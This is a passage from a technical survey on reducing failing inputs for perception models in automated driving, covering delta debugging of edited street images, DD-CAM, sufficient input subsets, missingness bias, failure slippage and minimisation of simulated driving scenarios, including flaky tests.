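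When the failure is a missed object, the reduction has no detection to preserve. If the oracle reports a failure whenever no detection matches the missed pedestrian's reference box, almost any edited image fails, even one with the pedestrian painted over. Then ddmin keeps deleting until the image is blank. The engineer could drop the pedestrian from the reference list whenever an edit removes them from the image, but the search might then delete everything except a hand or a shoe, which nobody would expect a model to detect.

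The solution is to keep the pedestrian fixed and delete only the surroundings. For ddmin to work, the model must miss the pedestrian in the full image and detect the same pedestrian when everything else is gone. If it misses the pedestrian even on an empty background, the pedestrian may be too small or too dark. The empty background may also have caused the miss, since the gaps in the ground points showed that detectors use the surroundings as evidence.

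Wang and Su's experiments confirm that surroundings can cause a detector to miss an object. They pasted an extra object into ordinary photos without covering any existing object, then compared the detections with those in the original photo, ignoring the new object. In one street scene, adding a vehicle made a detector miss a cyclist and several cars it had previously found. Across eight general-purpose detectors, none built specifically for driving, 38,345 of 292,206 altered images (13.1%) produced errors.

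In a smaller trial by Wang and Su, adding an object close to an existing one caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions. An engineer reducing an input in which a pedestrian was missed might therefore expect the objects closest to the pedestrian to matter most. Wang and Su also borrow an idea from delta debugging, but they use it to move the added object to new positions that still cause an error, not to remove anything.

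### A missed pedestrian, step by step

In this invented example, a pedestrian stands in front of a delivery van, and a litter bin hides their lower legs. The model misses the pedestrian. An engineer keeps the pedestrian unchanged and lists ten other elements that an inpainting tool can remove: a row of houses (1), a tree (2), two parked cars (3 and 4), a road sign (5), the van (6), a lamp post (7), a cyclist (8), the bin (9) and a zebra crossing (10).

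The oracle first checks whether the edit has spoiled the pedestrian's outline. If so, the test is unresolved. Otherwise, the test passes if the model outputs a pedestrian box whose IoU with the reference box is above 0.5, and fails if not. The reference box covers the whole body, including the legs behind the bin.

In this scene, the model detects the pedestrian whenever the van is gone. When the inpainting tool removes the bin, it fills in the pedestrian's missing legs convincingly against an empty road, but if the van is still there, it smears the van's white paint across the pedestrian's legs and waist. The table shows the search, omitting repeated tests.

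| Current elements | Chunks | New tests | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2 | {1,2,3,4,5} passes; {6,7,8,9,10} fails | Delete 1 to 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | {6,7,8} is unresolved; {9,10} passes | Split into 4 chunks |
| 6 to 10 | 4 | {6,7} is unresolved; {8}, {9}, {10} and {8,9,10} pass; {6,7,9,10} fails | Delete 8 |
| 6, 7, 9, 10 | 3 | {6,7,10} is unresolved; {6,7,9} fails | Delete 10 |
| 6, 7, 9 | 2 | None | Split into 3 chunks |
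| 6, 7, 9 | 3 | {6} is unresolved; {7} and {7,9} pass; {6,9} fails | Delete 7 |
| 6, 9 | 2 | None | Stop |

After 16 tests, the van and the bin remain. The van remains because the model detects the pedestrian without it, while the bin remains only because the oracle could not judge the image without it. If the engineer edits the bin out by hand and gets a clean image, one more test will show whether the failure depends on it.

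The result also depends on the IoU threshold. With the bin present and the van absent, the model outputs a box that stops at the top of the bin and covers the upper 70% of the pedestrian. The box's IoU is 0.7, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5 but would count as a miss at 0.75. At the higher threshold, ddmin would need only five tests to reduce the scene to the bin alone, and the result would not include the van, which made the model lose the pedestrian completely.

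### DD-CAM: delta debugging inside an image classifier

Khadka and colleagues' method, DD-CAM, uses delta debugging to explain why an image classifier chose a label. It removes units inside the network rather than pixels from the input image, and preserves the label the network gave, whether or not it was correct. They did not apply it to driving.

The units come from a late layer. In a convolutional network, which looks for patterns by passing small filters across the image, they are feature maps, each recording where one pattern occurs. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, they are 196 patch tokens, each a list of numbers for one patch. DD-CAM works as follows:

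1. Run the network on the image, and store the top label and the late layer's units.
2. Split the units into two chunks. Set one chunk to zero and run the rest of the network. If the top label stays the same, delete that chunk for good and repeat this step with the remaining units.
3. If no chunk can go, double the number of chunks and try again. Stop when zeroing any single remaining unit changes the label.
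4. Weight each remaining unit by how far the label's score falls without it, and combine the units into a heat map over the image.

Unlike ddmin, DD-CAM never tests a small chunk on its own, a type of test that almost never succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' compiler benchmarks. It also avoids having to choose a replacement value for removed units, because zero means that a unit is inactive.

For networks whose last stage only adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each unit only once, in sequence. They state that the result is still 1-minimal, but this doesn't hold in general, because a unit's contribution can be negative. Suppose three units contribute +4, +3 and −5 to the label's lead over its only rival, giving a lead of 2. Removing the first unit would make the lead −2 and removing the second would make it −1, so the search keeps both. Removing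 the third raises the lead to 7, so the search removes it. Either of the two remaining units would now be enough by itself, but the search doesn't test them again.

Khadka and colleagues tested DD-CAM on 2,000 photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using six convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They divided the networks into three groups and compared DD-CAM's heat maps with those of seven other methods on six measures. DD-CAM scored best in 15 of the 18 comparisons, sometimes narrowly. One measure is how much the network's confidence falls when the heat map replaces the original image. The average drop for the two groups of convolutional networks was 13.9% and 16.1%, compared with 15.1% and 16.8% for the next best method. The difference was larger for the transformers, at 8.3% compared with 13.8%. DD-CAM took 47 to 166 times as long as Grad-CAM, a common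 method that needs no search.

A second test used a ninth network, trained on chest X-rays, and 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of disease. DD-CAM's highlighted regions had an average IoU of 0.263 with the radiologists' boxes, compared with 0.181 for the best of the other methods and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. DD-CAM's regions covered 69% of the area inside the boxes, but only 31% of what it highlighted was inside them, which is too imprecise to show exactly where the evidence was.

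Part of this imprecision comes from enlarging a small grid of units to the size of the image, as Khadka and colleagues acknowledge. Removing internal units also differs from removing parts of the picture, because by the last block of a transformer each token contains information from other patches. Zeroing the van's token would therefore not remove every trace of the van. The result is a set of units inside the network rather than a smaller image that an engineer could send to a supplier or run on another model. An outside tester would also need access to the network's internal values.

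A version for driving would have to preserve a bounding box as well as a label. This seems feasible for a phantom object, because there is a detection to preserve. For a missed pedestrian, the tester would again have to protect the evidence of the pedestrian from deletion, which is difficult when that evidence is spread across units that also represent the van.

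## Does the reduced input still show the original failure?

In the last example, the search reduced the street scene to a pedestrian, a van and a litter bin, and the model missed the pedestrian in this edited picture. That does not establish that the van caused the model to miss the pedestrian in the original photo. The edited picture may not be a valid input, the reduction may have ended on a different failure, or the photo may contain other minimal failing inputs that the search did not find.

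Most of the evidence on these problems comes from image classifiers. Researchers have mainly reduced images while preserving the classifier's label, which was usually correct. The results therefore apply more directly to phantom objects than to missed ones, because a phantom object is also an output that can be preserved.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced a method that resembles delta debugging but uses the model's confidence to guide the search. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the model's confidence in its answer at or above a chosen threshold when an average value replaces every other pixel. If f is the confidence, x_S is the image with everything outside the set S masked, and τ is the threshold, then f(x_S) ≥ τ. The search is a form of backward selection:

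1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, running the model each time.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least. Repeat from step 1 until no pixels remain.
3. Put the pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. These pixels are a sufficient input subset.
4. Mask that subset in the original image and search the remaining pixels for another. Stop when they can no longer reach τ.

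Suppose a model reports a car with 97% confidence in an image made of four patches, A to D, and the threshold is 90%. Masking B lowers the confidence least, to 95%. Masking C as well lowers it to 86%, but then masking A raises it to 93%, with only D visible. The subset is therefore {D}. A search that stopped when the confidence first fell below 90% would have returned A, C and D.

The result is 1-minimal because the search always masks the pixel that matters least. If masking that pixel takes the confidence below the threshold, masking any other would too. But testing every remaining pixel at every step is slow. Finding one subset of a 32 × 32 pixel image takes 524,800 runs.

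### The overinterpretation experiments

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied this method to three convolutional networks using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes. With the threshold at 99% confidence, the average subset contained less than 5% of the image. These scattered pixels looked like noise to people. The researchers called the problem overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful.

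They then kept 5% of the pixels in every image, chosen either by backward selection or at random. They tested the original networks on these reduced images and trained new networks only on them. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Original, full images | Original, selected 5% | Original, random 5% | Retrained, selected 5% | Retrained, random 5% |
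|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

On average, the original networks were 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident about the selected 5% of each image than about the full image. Four people shown 100 of these reduced images identified 19.2% of them, compared with about 94% for full images and 10% for guessing.

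For ImageNet, whose photos are much larger, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that masks many pixels at once. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. In photos of a traffic light and a street sign, the sufficient pixels were in the sky. A network retrained on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full images.

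### Meaningless patterns or damaged images?

These results have two possible explanations. The networks may really rely on patterns that mean nothing to people, in which case a similar driving model might report a traffic light because of a patch of sky. Or the masking may have taken the networks so far outside their training data that their outputs are weak evidence of how they classify whole photos.

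Carter and colleagues favour the first explanation, mainly because of the retraining results. A network trained only on remnants, for which mostly blank images are normal, classified new remnants almost as accurately as the original network classified whole photos. The remnants must therefore contain information about the class, but this doesn't show that the original network used that information when classifying whole photos.

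The positions of the remaining pixels may also reveal the original network's answer. That network's confidence determined which pixels stayed in both the training and test images, so a new network might learn to infer the answer from their arrangement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns more generally that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information.

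Changing how parts of the image are removed is a better way to separate the two explanations. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed square patches from ImageNet photos. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For a small vision transformer, they deleted the corresponding tokens, so the network received no data for those patches.

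ResNet-50's predictions soon changed as patches were blacked out, even when the least relevant patches were removed first. With half of each image blacked out, it labelled many photos as mazes, crossword puzzles or cartons, apparently because of the black squares. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or predicted a related class. Jain and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, which made it much less likely to change its prediction. This is strong evidence that black patches themselves cause errors in convolutional networks, an effect called missingness bias.

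Random masking changed most of ResNet-50's answers, while Carter and colleagues' networks stayed confident with 95% of the image gone. The difference probably comes from the search, which tries hundreds of thousands of masks and keeps those that preserve the answer. Some of these masks may preserve it for reasons unrelated to the original photo. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports a small test of this. The researchers used four photos and five randomly chosen labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel". For each label, they found pixels in every photo that made a vision transformer choose that label with over 90% confidence. Such pixels cannot explain the network's answer to the full photo. This search used the network's gradients to target each label, so it is unclear how often ddmin, which does not use gradients, would produce similar results.

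Using a transformer does not solve the problem if the engineer still paints over parts of the image. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

In a driving reduction, the effect of the fill would depend on the type of failure. If the fill makes a phantom disappear, ddmin restores the deleted pieces, and the result is larger than it should be. If the fill makes the model miss a pedestrian it would otherwise have detected, the oracle records that the failure persists, and ddmin deletes pieces that mattered. Missed pedestrians are the more dangerous case because the result looks small and convincing.

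*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) describes an image search experiment that replaced everything around an object with grey fill. The network's internal representation of the object shifted towards those of images with plain backgrounds, most strongly for small objects. A distant pedestrian on a grey background may therefore be a poor test of how a model handles the same pedestrian on a street.

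### Newer classifiers and object detectors

Carter and colleagues tested network designs from the mid-2010s, but newer ones can also classify images from very few pixels. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) reduced 1,000 ImageNet photos with 15 classifiers, replacing the removed pixels with a fixed value. The average portion left ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to 25% for an older Inception network. Three standard vision transformers needed 10% to 16%, and a transformer with about a billion parameters needed 5.4%.

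The size of a remnant is hard to interpret. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small remnants may be a sign of overfitting, but also point out that only a network that copes well with heavily masked images can produce them. Carter and colleagues found smaller remnants for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, whereas the 2025 study found larger ones, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image. The different oracles may explain this, since Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence and the 2025 study required only that the top label stay the same.

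In one misclassified photo, the most accurate networks labelled a grey fox "hyena". For this answer they needed pixels around the middle and rear of the body, but not the tail, whose black stripe helps people identify the species. These pixels explain the mistake more plausibly than a few pixels of sky would.

The LiDAR experiments showed that detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence, and camera-image detectors do too. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) describes an experiment that started with objects on a black background and gradually revealed the rest of the photo. The detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLO both reached their highest scores, 90.2% and 87%, with 100 pixels of background visible on each side of the object.

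An edit gives clearer evidence if the scene still looks ordinary afterwards. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) includes a photo of a dog and a frisbee in which the tested version of YOLO appeared to use features of the dog to detect the frisbee. When the researchers removed the dog by inpainting, the detector missed the frisbee. This suggests that the detector depended on the dog in the original photo, unless the inpainting itself caused the miss.

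### What people can judge

People can check whether an image looks realistic and whether they recognise what it shows. The results can differ, since a pedestrian on a plain grey background is easy to recognise but not realistic.

Carter and colleagues tested whether four people could recognise images when only some of the pixels were visible. The participants mostly failed with 5% of the pixels, but their accuracy rose as more of the image became visible. Woodlief and colleagues checked their edited street photos for realism and rejected many of them, even though each had only one edit. A reduction makes many edits in succession, so its final image could easily be less realistic.

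### When the reduction ends on a different failure

Delta debugging can end on a different failure from the one it started with, as the unclosed HTML tag showed. This failure slippage can happen even if every edited image looks realistic. Suppose a model misses a pedestrian because of a van behind them. Midway through the search, the inpainting tool replaces a tree with dark pavement, and the pedestrian's dark coat no longer stands out. The model would now miss the pedestrian even without the van, so ddmin deletes the van. The oracle recorded a missed pedestrian each time, even though the cause changed.

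An oracle that examines only the final object list can't detect when a failure has slipped, meaning that the reduced input triggers a different failure from the original. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that changes an object's surroundings while keeping the object the same, distinguishes two effects on a detector. The detector may produce fewer candidate boxes or give a candidate less confidence, and either can lead to a miss. If the model produced a candidate for the pedestrian in the original image but its confidence fell just short of the threshold, while the reduced image produces no candidate at all, the failure has probably slipped.

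Research on software that checks code for security flaws indicates how common a related problem can be. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja and colleagues trained three types of neural network to flag vulnerable C and C++ functions. They then used delta debugging to delete tokens from functions that a network had correctly flagged. They accepted a deletion only if the remaining code compiled, the network still flagged it, and it contained either the original bug or no bug. The last condition ruled out deletions that introduced a new bug.

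They then checked whether the reduced code still contained the original bug. If it didn't, a warning that was correct for the original code was a false alarm for the reduced code. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a network flags. Signal-aware recall counts a flagged function only if its reduced version still contains the bug. The ranges below cover the three networks, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

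| Test functions | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Correct warnings that became false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (artificial) | 95.4–99.7% | 58.4–62.7% | 37–39% |
| Juliet (artificial) | 98.6–99.9% | 76.0–77.0% | 23% |
| GitHub projects (real) | 54.9–69.8% | 46.2–60.8% | 13–16% |

In every case, the search shortened at least 85% of the functions, by 39% to 46% on average. In one example, the network still predicted a vulnerability after the search had deleted the assignment that wrote past the end of a block of memory.

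Suneja and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned features unrelated to vulnerabilities. Their evidence is stronger than evidence from a masked photo because the reduced code is still valid C or C++. But the example above contains an endless loop and a line that does nothing. Programmers rarely write either, so unfamiliar input may explain some of the results. Perception testers also have no equivalent of the compiler or the bug checker that made these tests possible.

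### Several minimal failing inputs

An image can contain more than one minimal input that produces the same output. In a photo of an apple, for example, Kelly and colleagues found three different regions that were each enough for the detection. If several regions are each enough to make a model detect a phantom car, repairing its response to one of them may not stop the detection.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet photo into 49 patches and tried to count the minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a convolutional network's original confidence. Their most thorough search found an average of 1.87 sets per image when sets could not share patches, and 4.51 when two sets could share one. However, their breakdown lists only one set for 79% of images when no overlap is allowed, which implies an average closer to 1.2. Some images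 clearly have more than one set, but it is uncertain how many do.

The search method also affects which set of pixels an engineer sees. In Carter and colleagues' study, the pixels for ResNet20 were concentrated along the bottom edge of the image because of how the algorithm chose between equally unimportant pixels. An engineer could have mistaken this pattern for a property of the network.

Different models often need different pixels. One ResNet18 network correctly classified 94.8% of the remnants selected for it, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of them. Kelly and colleagues (2025) compared the best networks of each type and found that their remnants overlapped by between 0.14 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt often needed different regions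 of the same image. So if a remnant stops causing a failure after a company retrains its model, the original problem may still be there.

Showing engineers only one reduced input can give them a false picture of the model. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people predicted how a network would respond to partly hidden images. Ordinary heat maps did not help them. A diagram showing several regions, each sufficient for the network's classification, and what happened when patches were missing from each, raised their accuracy from 57% to 86%.

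### Checking a reduced failure

A stricter oracle is the most direct protection against slippage. For a phantom, it could require the same class and position as in the original image, with similar confidence, and treat a test as unresolved if the edit causes new errors elsewhere. The drawback is more unresolved tests, like the one that left the litter bin in the street scene. For one of Suneja and colleagues' networks, the search could not shorten 534 Juliet functions, 476 of which contained Windows headers that would not compile on the researchers' Linux system.

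Realistic fill reduces the risk that the model is responding to the editing, although inpainting and blurring have the drawbacks described earlier. Sridhar and colleagues propose keeping the black fill and correcting the model's output with a linear formula, fitted so that masked images receive the same answer as the originals. This may improve explanations, but it is unsuitable as an oracle for input minimisation. The reduction has to test whether the model still gives its original answer, and the correction pushes the output towards that answer.

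An engineer can also apply the same edits to images that the model handles correctly. If grey rectangles make the model miss pedestrians it normally detects, a miss in a scene full of grey rectangles is weak evidence about the original failure.

Testers should also check the result against the original scene by removing only the van from the full photo and rerunning the model. If the van was necessary for the miss, the model should now detect the pedestrian. The reduction tested whether the van was sufficient together with whatever else remained. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats these as separate properties and notes that searching for the best sufficient or necessary set is computationally hard. Checking one suspected object takes only one edit and one run. However, if a parked lorry would cause the same miss by itself, the model will still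 miss the pedestrian after the van is removed, even though the van is a real cause.

Repeating the reduction with different starting orders and fills can reveal such alternatives and expose results that depend on the fill. Jain and colleagues used eight fill colours with LIME, a common tool that ranks image regions by importance, and found that its explanations for ResNet-50 agreed with each other little better than random ones. Step 4 of the sufficient input subset method masks each result and searches again, which finds only results with no elements in common, so it would miss a second failing combination that also includes the van. Each repetition requires more computation, and agreement between runs is not conclusive if they all use the same inpainting tool, because the tool may introduce the same artefact each time.

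## How are failing driving scenarios reduced in simulation?

Reducing a failure in a simulator avoids most of the doubts about edited images, because the engineer edits the scene before the simulator generates any sensor data. The input is a scenario, a description of the road, weather, road users and their movements that the simulator can run.

### From the image to the scene

Removing a vehicle from a simulated street leaves a scene that a car could encounter, which is rarely true of a photo with holes in it. A rendered street still differs from a photo, however, and a perception model may respond to the difference. Removing whole road users also takes fewer tests because there are few of them. With 20 road users, ddmin needs at most 460 tests, compared with 39,004 for an image cut into 196 patches, although each test takes a whole simulated drive.

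The simulated car keeps driving after a detection error, so a tester can judge the error by its effect on the drive. The test fails if the car hits something or leaves its lane. The tester does not have to decide how closely the detected and true bounding boxes must overlap, and missing a pedestrian who was never in danger does not count as a failure.

Different errors can lead to the same crash. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the example of a car that doesn't stop for the vehicle ahead. Its perception module may have missed the vehicle, or a wrongly configured control module may never have sent the brake signal. An oracle that checks only for a collision can't distinguish these errors, which makes failure slippage hard to notice.

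In a hypothetical example, a car following a lorry at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian and hits them. When the search removes the lorry, the car drives at 50 km/h, detects the pedestrian, but brakes too late and still hits them. The oracle records a collision both times, so the search leaves the lorry out, and the reduced scenario now shows a speed problem instead of the perception failure. To prevent this, the oracle could also check the object list and require that the model failed to detect the pedestrian in both runs.

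Judging a reduced scenario by its consequence also depends on the simulator detecting that consequence. *ICSFuzz* (2024) points out that existing simulation-based testing tools assume the simulator's collision detector is always right. If the detector misses a collision during a reduction, the search puts back a road user that had nothing to do with the failure. If it reports a collision that didn't happen, the search may remove a road user that was involved in the failure.

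A drive is also harder to edit than a single image because the car's software runs in a loop. Its modules may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and each steering or braking command changes what the sensors record next. Deleting a parked car near the start can therefore change the rest of the drive.

### Few studies reduce driving scenarios

The mapping study found only 15 papers on debugging automated road vehicles, as opposed to testing them. Its search for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025 returned 6,641 results, of which the reviewers screened the 2,000 that the database ranked most relevant.

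Only four of the 15 reduce a failing scenario. Two remove entities, such as other vehicles, and two remove frames, which shortens the scenario. The mapping study describes no method that deletes part of a camera image or a LiDAR scan. The count doesn't cover all the relevant work, because the reviewers left out robots that don't drive on roads and may have missed papers ranked below the first 2,000.

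### Removing other road users

Arcaini, Zhang and Ishikawa (2022) developed one of the two entity-level methods. They had been generating test scenarios for an industrial partner's path planner, the software that chooses a car's route through traffic. Many scenarios contained road users unrelated to the failure, which made its cause hard to find.

One method removes some of the road users and runs the scenario again. If the car still behaves as in the original test, for example by colliding, those road users stay out. The method continues until it has classified every road user as necessary or removable. It can use one of three policies, called single, binary and adaptive, to choose which undecided road users to remove next. In a comparison of the three, the binary policy usually found the minimal scenario in the fewest attempts, but the adaptive policy did better in some cases.

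A planner works from a list of objects rather than from images. The experiments show that removing road users is a practical way to simplify a planning failure, but they did not test this on perception failures.

Unlike lines of text, road users also affect each other. According to the mapping study, one vehicle may delay another and so change when it meets the car under test. For example, a tractor might hold up a motorcycle that later collides with the car at a junction. The tractor never comes near the car, but without it the motorcycle would clear the junction before the car arrives and there would be no crash.

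A search would therefore keep the tractor, even though it does not help explain why the car failed to stop for the motorcycle. The engineer could make the motorcycle repeat its original movements exactly and then delete the tractor. The scenario would be smaller, but the motorcycle would slow down for no visible reason.

### Reducing a robot's surroundings

Von Stein and Elbaum, in *Automated Environment Reduction for Debugging Robotic Systems*, removed objects of any kind, not only other vehicles. They used the Husky, a wheeled ground robot, in three worlds built in the open-source robot simulator Gazebo. One world had 43 objects, including two asphalt surfaces separated by a ditch one metre wide and two metres deep, where the robot got stuck. Another had 36 objects, mostly loose boards in a pile with a narrow path through it. In the third, a problem with friction developed over time.

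A search can split a file into chunks of neighbouring lines, but objects scattered around a robot have no such order, so Von Stein and Elbaum tried two ways of grouping them. One grouped objects close together in space. The other divided the robot's run into equal time periods, to separate the objects it met shortly before the failure from those it met earlier.

The tool then ordered the reduced worlds, for example starting with the objects closest to where the robot failed, and ran the robot in each. If the robot failed in the same way, based mainly on its position, the tool continued from that smaller world. If it didn't, the tool ran the same world three more times before moving on. It then raised the number of groups by one, whereas ddmin would have doubled it.

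The search removed 78% of the objects on average, and the largest reductions exceeded 95% within two hours. Von Stein and Elbaum also report that the worlds shrank by an average factor of about 8. This is higher than the factor of 4.5 that corresponds to a 78% reduction, because a few very large reductions, up to a factor of 21, raise the average factor much more than the average percentage.

In the ditch world, the robot steered using only a compass, a motion sensor and wheel rotation. It had no way to detect the ditch, so its failure was not a perception failure. The results show that a search can automatically simplify a three-dimensional scene, but not how well the search would work on a scene where a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian.

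They also describe a problem with objects that support each other. If a plank leans against a wall, the tool can detect that the two are touching but not that the plank needs the wall to stay up. Deleting the wall to simplify the world makes the plank fall, which adds a new obstacle. Road scenes have similar links, such as between a trailer and the car towing it.

### Shortening an accident recording

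The two frame-level methods in the mapping study start from a recording of a failure. Minnerup, Lenz and colleagues (2016) save the exact internal state of the driving software at the moment it fails. A developer can then reload that state and step through the few processing cycles around the failure, without replaying the drive that led to it.

ACAV, which Sun, Poskitt and colleagues published in 2024, first cuts the recording down to the period in which the accident developed, using the map, the detected road users, the software's predictions of their movements and the planned path. It then checks the remaining events, including messages between the perception, prediction and planning modules, against safety rules to identify those that contributed to the accident.

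According to the mapping study, ACAV selects what to cut by analysing the recording, whereas delta debugging reruns the system after every deletion. Analysis probably takes much less computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining frames are enough to reproduce the accident, or that all of them are necessary.

ROCAS, by Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), is the other entity-level method. It minimises the input by keeping only the road users and objects that triggered the accident, then uses this smaller scenario to look for the fault inside the software. It changes the scenario and the software's internal state together, runs the system again, and looks for the module whose output first differs from its output in a reference run that doesn't fail.

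### Removing faults instead of objects

*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a list of communication faults and leaves all the traffic in place. The faults affect V2X, the radio messages that connected vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. The tool delays, drops or alters these messages in the driving simulator CARLA. For example, a traffic light might turn red while the last message the car received still reports green.

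To check whether a faulty message caused a crash, the tool runs two versions of each scenario. In the first, the car acts on the messages it receives, and in the second, it acts on the true state of the traffic. The tool accepts the scenario as a communication failure only if the car breaks the safety requirement in the first version but not in the second. It then looks for the smallest set of faults that still meets this condition.

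If a scenario has a frozen traffic light message, a delayed position message and an error in the junction map, the frozen message alone may be enough to cause the crash. The tool would then drop the other two faults. The smallest set of faults is sometimes empty. For example, if a crossing vehicle has no transmitter, the car never detects it, and the failure occurs without any added fault.

Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition than 1-minimality because theirs requires the smallest possible number of faults. Meeting this requirement is realistic for a short list, since three faults have only seven non-empty combinations.

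An engineer could also use the paired runs to test perception, running the car once with its own perception model and once with the simulator's true list of objects. If it crashes both times, the perception model is not the only explanation. In the example with the lorry, this would have exposed the slippage, because at 50 km/h the car would have hit the pedestrian even with perfect perception. But removing a lorry changes the traffic, unlike removing a communication fault, so the engineer would have to repeat the control run after each deletion.

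### Why delta debugging may not be enough

*Towards Simplification of Failure Scenarios for Machine Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Shin and Pennada, 2024) defines the general problem as finding the minimum set of a scenario's entities that still causes the same failure in a given system. Entities can be moving, such as vehicles and pedestrians, or fixed, such as trees, buildings and traffic signs. Shin and Pennada argue that this problem is difficult to solve.

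Several sets of entities, possibly with no members in common, may each cause the same failure. Shin and Pennada argue that conventional techniques can't handle this efficiently because they assume monotony and unambiguity. This is a good reason to interpret ddmin's results carefully, but ddmin needs neither assumption to find a 1-minimal scenario.

The number of possible sets also grows exponentially. Twenty entities have more than a million subsets, and testing them all at a minute each would take two years, while ddmin's 460 tests would take less than eight hours. The 1-minimal scenario that ddmin finds is often good enough for diagnosing a failure.

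A third difficulty is that other companies may have supplied parts of the system, so the tester may not have the source code or documentation. In that case, the tester cannot use methods such as ROCAS that change the software's internal state, but can still use delta debugging, which needs only the input and the verdict.

The fourth and most serious reason is that a single run in a detailed simulator can take minutes or hours. At ten minutes a run, the 460 tests would take more than three days.

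Shin and Pennada propose replacing most simulation runs with a surrogate, a fast model that predicts whether a reduced scenario would still fail. A search algorithm would use these predictions to choose which scenarios to simulate. Their paper does not test this plan, and a surrogate could be wrong about the unusual cases that a reduction is meant to find.

In one of the failing scenarios inspected by hand, removing the roadside buildings made no difference, but changing the weather from clear to rainy prevented the collision. The clear weather was therefore part of what caused the failure, although clear weather may seem simpler and easier to drive in than rain. Weather also can't be deleted like a vehicle, only exchanged for other weather, so the engineer has to decide which setting counts as "removed".

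### When the same scenario gives different results

A flaky test can give different results when run again on the same input, and driving simulators produce many such tests. Valle and colleagues report figures from Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024), who studied several set-ups for testing automated driving. Soft flakiness, where the measurements vary between runs, affected between 4% and 68% of the generated tests. Hard flakiness, where the verdict changes, reached 74% in some set-ups.

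The variation has several sources, including rounding in the physics calculations and the order in which the computer runs parallel tasks. Perception is another source, because a neural network takes slightly more or less time to process each image depending on what else the computer is doing. The next image then comes from a slightly different place on the road, and the network may detect something different in it.

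Von Stein and Elbaum's tool relaxes ddmin's assumption of determinism by allowing three reruns of each smaller world and accepting it if the failure recurs at least once. They state that this works if the failure appears in at least a third of runs. But a failure that appears in exactly a third of runs has a 20% chance of not appearing in the first run or any of the three reruns.

If a failure appears in a share p of independent runs, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the results for different failure rates.

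| Runs in which the failure appears | Chance of missing it in three runs | Chance of missing it in four runs | Runs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 5 |
| 30% | 34.3% | 24.0% | 9 |
| 10% | 72.9% | 65.6% | 29 |

If a failure appears in 30% of runs, three reruns will miss it about a third of the time, and reducing that risk below 5% takes nine runs. If each run takes a minute, nine runs of each of ddmin's 460 tests would take almost three days. The risk of a miss also accumulates over a search. If a reduction requires ten correct deletions and the failure rate stays at 30%, nine runs per test give only a 66% chance of recognising all ten at the first attempt.

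More runs also make the opposite mistake, deleting an object that matters, more likely if one recurrence is enough to accept a deletion. Suppose removing an object cuts the failure rate from 30% to 5%. The failure would still occur at least once in four runs 19% of the time, and in nine runs 37% of the time. The search would then delete the object and continue from a scenario that rarely fails. To avoid both mistakes, the tester has to compare how often the failure occurs before and after each deletion.

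### Comparing failure rates during the search

Valle and colleagues built this comparison into delta debugging. Their basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the original test repeatedly, group similar failures and select the most common group as the failure to preserve.
2. Discard everything after the moment of failure, then remove the first half of what is left.
3. Run the shortened test 30 times. Keep it if statistical tests find that the selected failure is no less frequent than in the original and has similar characteristics.
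4. If the shortened test is kept, remove a further piece from the beginning. Otherwise, put some of the removed part back. Halve the size of the piece each time, and stop when it is smaller than one element.

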